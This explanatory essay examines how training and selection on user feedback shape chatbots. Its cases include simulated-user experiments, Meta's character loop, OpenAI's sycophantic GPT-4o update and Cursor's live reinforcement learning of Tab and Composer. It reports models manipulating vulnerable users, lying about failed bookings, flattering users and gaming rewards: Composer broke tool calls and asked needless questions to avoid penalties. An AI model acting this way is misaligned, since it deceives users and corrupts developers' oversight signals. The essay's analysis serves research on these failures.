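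Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on feedback from users simulated by language models. In each round, the current chatbot talked with these users, who marked some conversations as good or bad. The researchers then updated its weights with KTO, a training method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels and doesn't need pairs of answers. They repeated this with each updated chatbot until the rewards stopped rising.

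They used four situations in which they expected trouble:

- In the therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful plans such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for giving it.
- In the booking conversations, a tool failed out of the user's sight, and users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it.
- In the advice conversations, users were unsure about doing something harmful, and their later ratings improved if they did it.
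- In the political conversations, users rewarded agreement with their views.

The chatbot began as a safety-trained version of Llama 3, and at first it almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage violence and drug use, to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and to agree with extreme political views. In the advice conversations it left out the drawbacks of harmful acts, so more users went ahead with them.

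In these experiments, every simulated user would reward the harmful behaviour. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning they would give a good rating to a response that harmed them. When only 2 per cent were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from details of their background and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the other users appropriate advice.

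To see how such a small group can have this effect, suppose ordinary users rate an honest response 0.8 and a manipulative one 0.1, while gameable users rate them 0.2 and 0.9.

| Behaviour | Average rating with 2 per cent gameable users |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.788 |
| Manipulative with everyone | 0.116 |
| Manipulative only with gameable users | 0.802 |

Manipulating everyone would sharply lower the chatbot's rating, but a model that can tell the groups apart gets the highest rating by treating them differently. The developer would see satisfaction rise by about 0.014 and have little reason to investigate. A later A/B test based on average ratings would also favour the manipulative version.

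The usual defences helped only partly. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, although the models did better on standard safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the problem, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. Results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were often normal, and for the chatbot trained with 2 per cent gameable users they were no different from the original model's.

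The researchers also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, and there it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. This may not show how the chatbot reached its answer, because a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produces its behaviour.

The main limitation is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. The experiment shows that several rounds of training can teach a model to find and exploit a harmful pattern in feedback, but not how many real people give such feedback. The researchers call their advice setting unrealistic, though they argue that a small minority of gameable users is enough for the problem to arise. They found the same kind of behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

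The chatbot learned to influence people, but it wasn't influence-seeking in Christiano's sense, because it could gain only a better rating in a conversation of one or two turns. Its behaviour is an extreme case of proxy optimization. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harmful behaviour didn't increase much. They expect better training methods to make long-term manipulation more effective.

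### Competing for simulated audiences

A company might also optimize measures other than ratings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win customers, votes and attention, then checked whether their messages had become more deceptive. "Moloch" is a name for competition that pushes everyone towards a result nobody wants.

The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source text, a model wrote two messages, and a simulated audience of 20 people chose between them. El and Zou trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's written comments. Each model trained for one round on 1,024 examples per task, and El and Zou tested it on another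 1,024.

GPT-4o then checked whether the messages misrepresented the products or added false information. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement over the untrained model.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
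| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception increased in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another reported a bombing's death toll as 80 instead of 78.

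The size of the effect is easy to overstate. Llama's increase in the sales task amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024, and repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches found between 1.76 and 2.54 per cent of them misleading. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent rise in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and the method that produced the 6.3 per cent rise increased deception by only 5.7 per cent. The "rise in sales" is a higher win rate in direct comparisons, not more products sold.

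On social media, false information almost tripled in Qwen's posts and fell by more than a quarter in Llama's, although both models became more popular with the simulated audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographics, misleading sales pitches and populist language still increased on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior on social media fell slightly. Competition for approval can reward deception, but how much depends on the audience and on what the model was already likely to say.

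In the only test with real people, participants compared 925 pairs of product descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama models. They chose the trained model's version 56.2 per cent of the time, close to its win rate with the simulated audience. This shows that the sales gains can carry over to real people, but not that deception caused them. Real buyers might also punish false claims once the product arrived, but the experiment ended before they could.

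As in Williams and colleagues' study, this is proxy optimization. The models became better at winning a choice between two messages, and nothing suggests that they tried to gain anything else. Because the experiment had only one round, it can't show whether deception would have kept growing. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's commercial service, OpenAI rejected the election task. They found no comparable restrictions on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

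### Training on live conversations

Some companies have used feedback from real customers in this way for years. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on the behaviour of people who used the Chai chatbot platform. The chatbot wrote several possible replies, and the system rejected those that the reward model scored low. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this made conversations up to 70 per cent longer and raised retention by more than 30 per cent. The chatbot's weights didn't have to change, because the system was selecting among replies. The researchers planned to keep retraining both the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations.

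Meta has since built a loop of this kind for the AI characters people can talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions made between January 2024 and September 2025, an average of about one every six weeks. The first seven came before the public launch, and the other eight reached real users. After each deployment, the developers collected new conversations and used them to help train the next version.

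According to Nie and colleagues, Meta filtered the logged conversations for privacy and safety before training on them, removed near-duplicates and limited each character to 3 per cent of the sample. Paid annotators compared possible responses, and their choices provided most of the reward. Meta also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a thumbs-up or react in other ways. It found these signals noisy and ended up using only predicted continuation and thumbs-up, to help select examples for fine-tuning. How to use the signals well in reinforcement learning remained an open question.

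Seven of the eight new models that Meta tested with users increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. Engagement breadth rose by up to 8.8 per cent and engagement depth by up to 19.4 per cent. The models also became better at following instructions about their characters, with violations falling from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent. A week is too short to reveal effects like the falling satisfaction in the three-week study of sycophantic AI, and engagement doesn't measure whether people were better off.

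Meta's system has the variation, measure, inheritance and repeated rounds that selection needs, all with real users. It also comes closer to influence-seeking than the simulated experiments do, because a chatbot that keeps people talking expands its own reach. But Meta chose engagement as the goal, and a model can succeed at it without having any aim of its own. Meta could also change the goal between versions. OpenAI promised such a change in April 2025, when it said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight in how it uses feedback.

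## The April 2025 GPT-4o update

Users influenced the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 twice, through ratings that OpenAI used in training and through a test that helped decide its release. OpenAI explained the failure in two reports, a short one that week and a much more detailed one on 2 May. In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* in the New York Times, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

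### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. It expected the change to be subtle, so it made no formal announcement and gave few details in its release notes. Altman did post on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

Users began complaining almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI found that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

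Staff watched usage figures and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, 27 April, they could see that the model wasn't behaving as they intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced the flattery quickly because it required no new weights. On Monday they began moving everyone back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. According to OpenAI's first report, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a version that lasted about four days still reached a very large audience.

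### How a small change in reward can reverse a ranking

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. It added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't say what the primary signal measured.

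An invented example shows how this could happen. A man tells ChatGPT that he has stopped answering his sister's calls because she criticised him, and he asks whether he was right. A frank answer suggests that he hear her out, and an agreeable answer praises him for protecting himself. The primary signal scores the frank answer 0.80 and the agreeable one 0.70. A second signal, which predicts users' approval, scores them 0.50 and 0.90. If the approval signal has weight w, the total rewards are

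frank answer: 0.80 + 0.50w

agreeable answer: 0.70 + 0.90w.

The frank answer scores higher as long as the weight w is below 0.25. At w = 0.2, it scores 0.90 and the other answer scores 0.88. At w = 0.3, the scores are 0.95 and 0.97. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.3 therefore reverses the ranking, even though the frank answer's advantage on the primary signal is unchanged.

Two changes can also reverse the ranking together when neither would do so alone. Suppose the approval signal stays at 0.2 but the update helps the model use its memory. The agreeable answer can now mention the man's earlier quarrels with his sister, which makes it look more helpful, so it scores 0.73 on the primary signal. The last column of the table applies the formula from Shapira and colleagues' analysis, with β set to 20, and assumes the model gave the two answers equally often before reinforcement learning.

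| Changes in the update | Reward for frank answer | Reward for agreeable answer | Agreeable answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.70 | 12% |
| Approval signal only | 0.90 | 0.88 | 40% |
| Memory only | 0.80 | 0.73 | 20% |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.91 | 55% |

With the approval signal alone, the frank answer still earns the higher reward, but agreeable answers become more than three times as common because the frank answer loses most of the margin the primary signal gave it. A developer who checked only which answer earned the higher reward would miss this increase and conclude that the new signal was safe.

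Stored notes about a user's opinions give a model more material to agree with. OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memory made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. Willison, who had been suspicious of the memory feature, also thought it might have contributed, though he wasn't certain.

It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. In its first report, OpenAI described learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of how it normally shapes its models. In its second, it said the April update had introduced an additional signal based on them. Both statements could be true if ratings had influenced earlier versions in another way, such as by helping staff choose training examples.

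Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, reporting that OpenAI teams examined the update and found they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. Neither their account nor OpenAI's describes an experiment in which staff removed one change at a time and retrained the model. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody has published a measure of how much.

### The test that overrode the testers

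The ratings affected the model's weights, while the A/B test affected which weights the public received.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and tried those on some users. The best performer was known inside the company as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day.

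The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off. It was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released HH anyway. In its second report, OpenAI called this the wrong decision and said it had relied on positive signals from users who tried the model.

The two accounts differ on what testers noticed. OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. Both accounts may be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning and gave its metrics more weight.

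OpenAI's prepared tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a method for doing so in 2022, and OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI was also studying emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made that work part of its review.

The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both measured whether users liked the answers. In the invented example, users' average approval rises from 0.55 to 0.72 after the two changes, while the average primary score falls only from 0.79 to 0.76. A reviewer would see a large gain in approval and a small loss that could be mistaken for noise. A test of whether people later regretted the advice might have given a different result.

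Training on user ratings and choosing releases by A/B test reinforced each other in this case, but a developer could remove either one and still have the other. If OpenAI had trained without the ratings, its candidate models might still have differed in how much they flattered, and the A/B test could still have picked the most flattering one. If it had kept the ratings but followed its testers' judgement, it would have trained the same model and perhaps never released it.

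The same A/B test also failed to predict the public reaction. People in the test liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. An average can improve while a minority becomes very unhappy, and ratings of single answers don't measure how tiresome constant praise becomes. Once HH was public, users could also compare their conversations, and they found that ChatGPT was telling many of them they were geniuses.

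### Daily return as a measure of success

Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure.

The company's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure, telling the New York Times that people's return shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is often true, and the measure has an advantage over a thumbs-up, because a person who received bad advice may stay away the next day. But people also return out of habit, or because they are lonely and the chatbot is always kind to them.

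OpenAI's research gave it some reason to worry. The company and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who agreed to use the chatbot daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more, so this doesn't show that heavy use harmed them. Either way, a version that increased use could look successful while attracting more use from people who were doing badly.

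Comparing versions by how many users return daily would favour a trait like HH's tendency to keep conversations going. The evidence that return rates influenced the choice comes from unnamed employees cited by the New York Times, although OpenAI had already said that it compares usage patterns, among other things, in A/B tests.

A chatbot that keeps people talking extends its own reach, which is the closest this case comes to influence-seeking, though there is no sign in either account that HH was pursuing reach or trying to survive the review. An influence-seeking model of the kind Christiano describes would have reason to restrain its flattery in front of the staff who could reject it, but during testing HH flattered them openly enough that they complained. Training and selection on approval are enough to explain this behaviour.

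The update produced an obvious change in a single release, whereas earlier theory might suggest that a bad trait would build up slowly over many versions. If OpenAI had spread the same change over ten updates, each step might have gone unnoticed.

### What remained after the rollback

The rollback removed the worst of the flattery but not all of it. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. GG had also improved at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further.

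GG complicates the thumbs-up explanation. If OpenAI introduced that signal only in April, something else must have made the March version sycophantic. It could have been earlier training, as the studies of open models suggest. The New York Times describes a series of updates in early 2025 that increased use of ChatGPT and made it act more like a friend. OpenAI may have selected gradually for warmth before the April update, though the published evidence doesn't establish how it chose each version.

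GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. By October 2026 people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. These cases don't prove that the chatbot caused the crises, and HH was available too briefly to account for many of them.

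OpenAI fixed the sycophancy that embarrassed it in public much faster than the sycophancy in private conversations. Users posted the model's absurd compliments on X, and the company knew about the problem within a weekend. Few outsiders saw the long private conversations in which a chatbot gradually confirmed someone's delusions. OpenAI's own investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and had not begun searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

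### Which promises OpenAI kept

In its second report, OpenAI promised to formally consider a model's personality and honesty before each launch, and to block the launch over problems with either, even if A/B results looked good. It said it would give more weight to its expert testers, add sycophancy evaluations to its review, and improve its tests of whether models follow the Model Spec. It also promised to sometimes let users opt in to an early "alpha" phase, and to announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

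The promise about sycophancy evaluations is the easiest to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the model in August, reports sycophancy results from both prepared conversations and early A/B tests. Evaluations of other behaviour came later. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance, with an October update to the model. By April 2026, OpenAI was simulating long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

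It is harder to tell whether a model's behaviour can now stop a launch. The best evidence that it can is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's release. But a company worried about cyberattacks has strong reasons to stop a model that exceeds its authorized scope, whatever it promised in 2025. With HH, OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold a popular chatbot because staff thought it too agreeable. It decided wrongly, and none of these documents describes it facing that choice again.

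Worse results on a test don't always stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though, on typical ChatGPT prompts, it had higher rates of some kinds of deceptive behaviour than GPT-5.4 Thinking and lower rates of others. The company suspected that its method of removing personal details from conversations had caused false alarms in the category for invented facts. That judgement may be reasonable, but staff still have to weigh imperfect numbers against the value of a launch, as they did in April 2025.

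OpenAI also began requiring Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before most of its staff could use them as coding agents, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It introduced this rule after its agents attacked Hugging Face and as the new model approached a critical level of cyber capability. The rule is consistent with OpenAI's promise to let a model's behaviour block its release, but the sycophancy episode wasn't the immediate reason for it.

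OpenAI has partly delivered on early testing. Nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5 before its release. But OpenAI selected these partners rather than letting any interested user join, and they may be less likely than ordinary users to talk to a model about their private lives.

Announcements have become more frequent. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after complaints that it was too formal, it told users that the changes were subtle and that internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy. A user quoted this notice in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's developer forum, and complained that "Great question!" was now appearing where it hadn't before. In April 2025 OpenAI might have made such a change without notice. But the notice contained no figures, so users had to take the test result on trust.

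OpenAI's promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight matters most for selection, but there is little public evidence about how the company has kept it. In October 2025, with competition growing, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal by making its product more useful, but the goal is close to the measure on which HH had done well.

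### Sycophancy in later models

After the April update, Fortune (2025) reported experts' view that there was no easy fix and that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers train their models. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 supports this view. The company said that changing a system prompt is easy but affects a model's responses less than changing its post-training. For GPT-5, it scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. This signal discouraged sycophancy, which is one way a model can win the user approval that the April update had rewarded.

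On conversations designed to provoke sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast main model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the main model gave free users sycophantic answers 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o did, and paying users 75 per cent less often. The A/B results are more persuasive because they come from a random sample of answers to real people, not from prompts OpenAI chose to be difficult.

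Both results come from OpenAI, which trained the model, and they face the problem MacDermott described. If OpenAI scored sycophancy similarly in training and testing, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid what the scoring detects, such as lavish praise, more than it learned to disagree. The A/B figures also describe an early version of GPT-5, before OpenAI made it warmer.

Outside researchers have also found improvements, though on related problems. Digital Trends reports that a study involving the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. Because these tests didn't rely on OpenAI's judgment or its reward signal, they are better evidence that the change was real.

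OpenAI has continued to adjust ChatGPT's sycophancy. In Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, a research lead at the company says that a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, is less sycophantic than the previous version, released only four weeks earlier. Users still disagree about how much has changed. Some told TechRadar that ChatGPT flatters as much as ever, but the journalist's own five informal trials, in *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, gave a different impression. These trials can't settle the matter. OpenAI's later tests of emotional reliance can't either, because they count answers that break its safety policies, and an answer can be too agreeable without breaking them.

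## Models updated every few hours from live use

In April 2025, OpenAI trained users' reactions into GPT-4o in a single release, which staff reviewed first. Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, has built two systems that update models from users' reactions several times a day. These are the closest existing cases to Christiano's 2021 story, in which AI systems keep learning from how their work turns out.

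### Teaching Tab when to show nothing

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. Jackson and colleagues report in their post on Tab that it handles over 400 million requests a day.

Often the best response is to suggest nothing, because the code so far doesn't reveal what the programmer will do next, and a wrong suggestion is distracting. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, handled this with a separate filter. The filter scored each suggestion using 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15 per cent. Cursor wanted the model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, rather than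 have a filter hide them, so it trained Tab on users' reactions.

Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

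0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25 per cent. Cursor sets the bar by choosing the numbers. If acceptance earned 0.5 and rejection lost 0.5, Tab would score best by showing only suggestions that users were more likely than not to accept.

The real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to make more suggestions elsewhere in the code. Without the size adjustment, trivial suggestions would score far too well. If users accepted a closing bracket 95 per cent of the time and a ten-line function 40 per cent of the time, the bracket would score 0.70 on average and the function 0.15, although the function saves much more typing.

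Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which relies on some randomness in what the model does. The training program estimates how to change the weights from

gradient of average reward = E[R × ∇ log π(a | s)],

where s is the state of the code, a is what the model did, π is the probability that it would do that, and R is the reward. As in other reinforcement learning, actions that earn a high reward become more likely.

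The estimate is accurate only if the model being updated produced the actions. After an update, the existing records of accepted suggestions come from the previous model, so Cursor has to release the new one to users and collect new records before it can update again. This is why it built a system that completes a cycle in two hours or less.

The resulting model makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accept its suggestions 28 per cent more often. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain was mostly in fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the earlier model, rejections would have fallen from 70 to about 49.

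Acceptance is still a proxy for good code. A programmer decides in a second or two, and a suggestion with a subtle bug earns the full reward if it looks right. Tab can do only limited harm, though, because it proposes one small change at a time to a person who is looking at the screen.

### A new Composer every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has more freedom. Given a request in plain language, it reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, which reproduce a programmer's computer well but not the programmer's behavior. Models that imitate users, like those in the experiments on manipulation by Williams and colleagues, also introduce errors. Training on live use removes that source of error, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, which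 Cursor published on 26 March 2026.

Each cycle takes about five hours and has five steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).
2. Cursor distils these records into reward signals.
3. The training system works out how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including CursorBench, its own set of software engineering tasks, to look for significant regressions.
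5. If the results are good, Cursor puts the checkpoint into service.

Every update is therefore still a version that Cursor has tested and could store. The review is much less thorough than OpenAI's review of GPT-4o, and it relies on automated tests, which catch only what they measure. If Cursor compares each checkpoint only with the previous one, a decline too small to count as significant could recur every cycle and add up.

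Composer's objective is noisy even with fresh data, so Cursor needs large batches of conversations to make progress. Jackson and colleagues add that training on an older model's conversations would raise the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Frequent updates speed up selection, but they also protect against this kind of over-optimization.

Cursor A/B tested the results on Composer 1.5 behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model. Agent edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 per cent less often, and response delay fell 10.3 per cent. If 80 of every 100 edits had stayed before, a relative gain of 2.28 per cent would raise that to about 82. Jackson and colleagues do not report starting rates, the number of users or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable these small gains are.

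### Two ways of avoiding a bad score

Composer found ways to earn reward that Cursor hadn't intended. One involved tool calls, the instructions an agent issues to open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, presumably treating them as noise. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

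Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training could produce the habit without the model planning it. Suppose success earns 1, failure loses 1, and Composer solves one kind of hard task 20 per cent of the time. An honest attempt then averages −0.6, so each round of updates makes honest attempts less likely. The probabilities of everything the model might do must add up to one, so broken calls become more likely even though they earn no reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, less than the −0.6 average for an honest attempt.

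The other hack was harder to recognize because it resembled good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentives never began to discourage asking. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Staff noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function until the behaviour stabilized.

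Tab also gets a reward of zero for showing nothing, and that works as intended because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But a programmer who has asked Composer for a change and gets an unnecessary question still needs the change. A small penalty for asking would shift the balance towards editing. If a good edit scores 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, the model does best to edit only when it has at least an even chance of success. If a question scores −0.4, the threshold falls to 30 per cent. Jackson and colleagues don't describe their correction.

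A model can also improve the kind of figures Cursor reported by asking unneeded questions. Suppose it attempts 80 routine edits and 20 risky ones, and users keep 95 per cent of the routine edits and half of the risky ones, or 86 in total. If the model asks a question instead of attempting ten of the risky edits, users keep 81 of 90. The survival rate rises from 86 to 90 per cent, but users get five fewer useful changes. Response times might fall too, since a question is shorter than an edit. Nothing suggests that this explains Cursor's A/B results, but the number of edits each version made would help readers interpret them.

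### Whether real users make cheating harder

Cursor accepts that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training, because the model can exploit every stage between the user's action and the reward. But Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes hacking harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to finish their work and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack alerts Cursor to a problem it can fix.

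This is partly true, especially in programming. Users get annoyed within minutes when code doesn't run, and a programmer who deletes an edit leaves a clear record. When a model flatters someone who asks about a quarrel, there may never be similar evidence that the answer was bad.

However, neither of Cursor's examples supports the argument well. When Composer broke a tool call, the user's reaction couldn't count against it, because Cursor discarded the example. When Composer asked needless questions, users may well have been irritated, but the reward didn't reflect that, and staff found the problem on a chart of how often the model made edits. They caught it because they were tracking a measure that wasn't part of the reward, which they could also do in a simulation.

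Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the May 2026 announcement of a newer version of Composer, describes simulated tasks in which an agent deletes a feature from a working program, Composer must rebuild it, and the program's tests check the result. In one case, Composer found a leftover file from a Python type checker and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode (the compiled form of a program) to reconstruct an outside library's interface. No user was present to object, and Cursor found and diagnosed both cases with monitoring tools.

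Jackson and colleagues also argue that "if our reward truly captures what users want", raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but reward hacking happens where the reward fails to capture what users want. Public complaints, which reached OpenAI outside the reward signal, ended GPT-4o's flattering update. Irritated customers may likewise write to Cursor or cancel their subscriptions. Customers who leave stop supplying data, so the next checkpoint is trained on data from those who stayed.

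Timing also limits what users can punish. Most exchanges with Composer are short, and Cursor gets feedback within an hour of an edit, so Composer can lose reward for code that fails immediately but not for a security hole discovered three weeks later. For the same reason, training does little to directly favour plans whose benefits arrive next month. The loop therefore fits the long-term influence-seeking in Christiano's 2019 essay poorly and fits his story about proxies better.

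### Longer tasks

Jackson and colleagues expect the delay to grow. As agents take on longer jobs in the background, a user may check in only every few hours or less often. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging finished work instead of a single edit. In March 2026, Cursor was adapting the loop to this and exploring versions of Composer trained for particular organisations or kinds of work.

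Users would then be more like the people in Christiano's 2021 story, who judge AI systems by results because they can't follow the plans. A programmer who reads each edit can object to the method, but one who comes back after an afternoon to a working feature is more likely to check only that it works.

Long tasks also fit the training method poorly. A user's verdict on a four-hour job arrives at about the same time as the next checkpoint. Lindh's *Introducing Projects* describes a Cursor feature, launched in September 2026, in which one coordinating agent keeps track of a job over months and delegates work to thousands of others. If a user gave a verdict after one month and Cursor were still updating every five hours, it could have produced more than 140 checkpoints by then. The verdict would describe a model far removed from the one in training, which Cursor's quick cycle is meant to avoid.

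Late feedback also reveals little about any one step, since a session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback at the point of a mistake. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, for example, the training program inserted a reminder listing the available tools and recorded how this changed the model's probabilities for that turn. It then trained the model to give those probabilities without the reminder. This method corrects small faults precisely, but someone has to decide what counts as a fault, so the developer's judgement matters more than users' approval.

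### What happened to the loop

It isn't clear whether Composer was still learning from live use at the end of 2026. When Cursor announced Composer 2.5 in May, it attributed the model's improvement to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods, and didn't mention real-time reinforcement learning. On the model's product page in August, Cursor still said it used live interactions to ship an improved Composer "multiple times a day". That line reads like a summary of the March post, so it is weak evidence that Composer was still learning from live use in August.

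Later changes at the company make it less certain that the loop is still running, though they don't show that anyone switched it off. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026). According to Cursor's *Grok 4.6*, a help page from the same month, Composer wasn't being withdrawn and would remain the choice for speed and low cost in everyday coding. By early November, however, the menu of models on the company's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok and not Composer. On 30 November the product became Grok Build, as reported in Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). By then SpaceX had merged Cursor's product and machine-learning teams with its own, according to ITmedia's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026).

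Even if the live updates continued, their effects may not have lasted from one major version to the next. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same starting point as Composer 2, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Composer 2.5 would therefore not have inherited any changes that live updates made to Composer 2's weights, though Cursor could have carried over their effects through training data or reward design. The next version may start from a different model, since Cursor told a congressional investigation that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models*.

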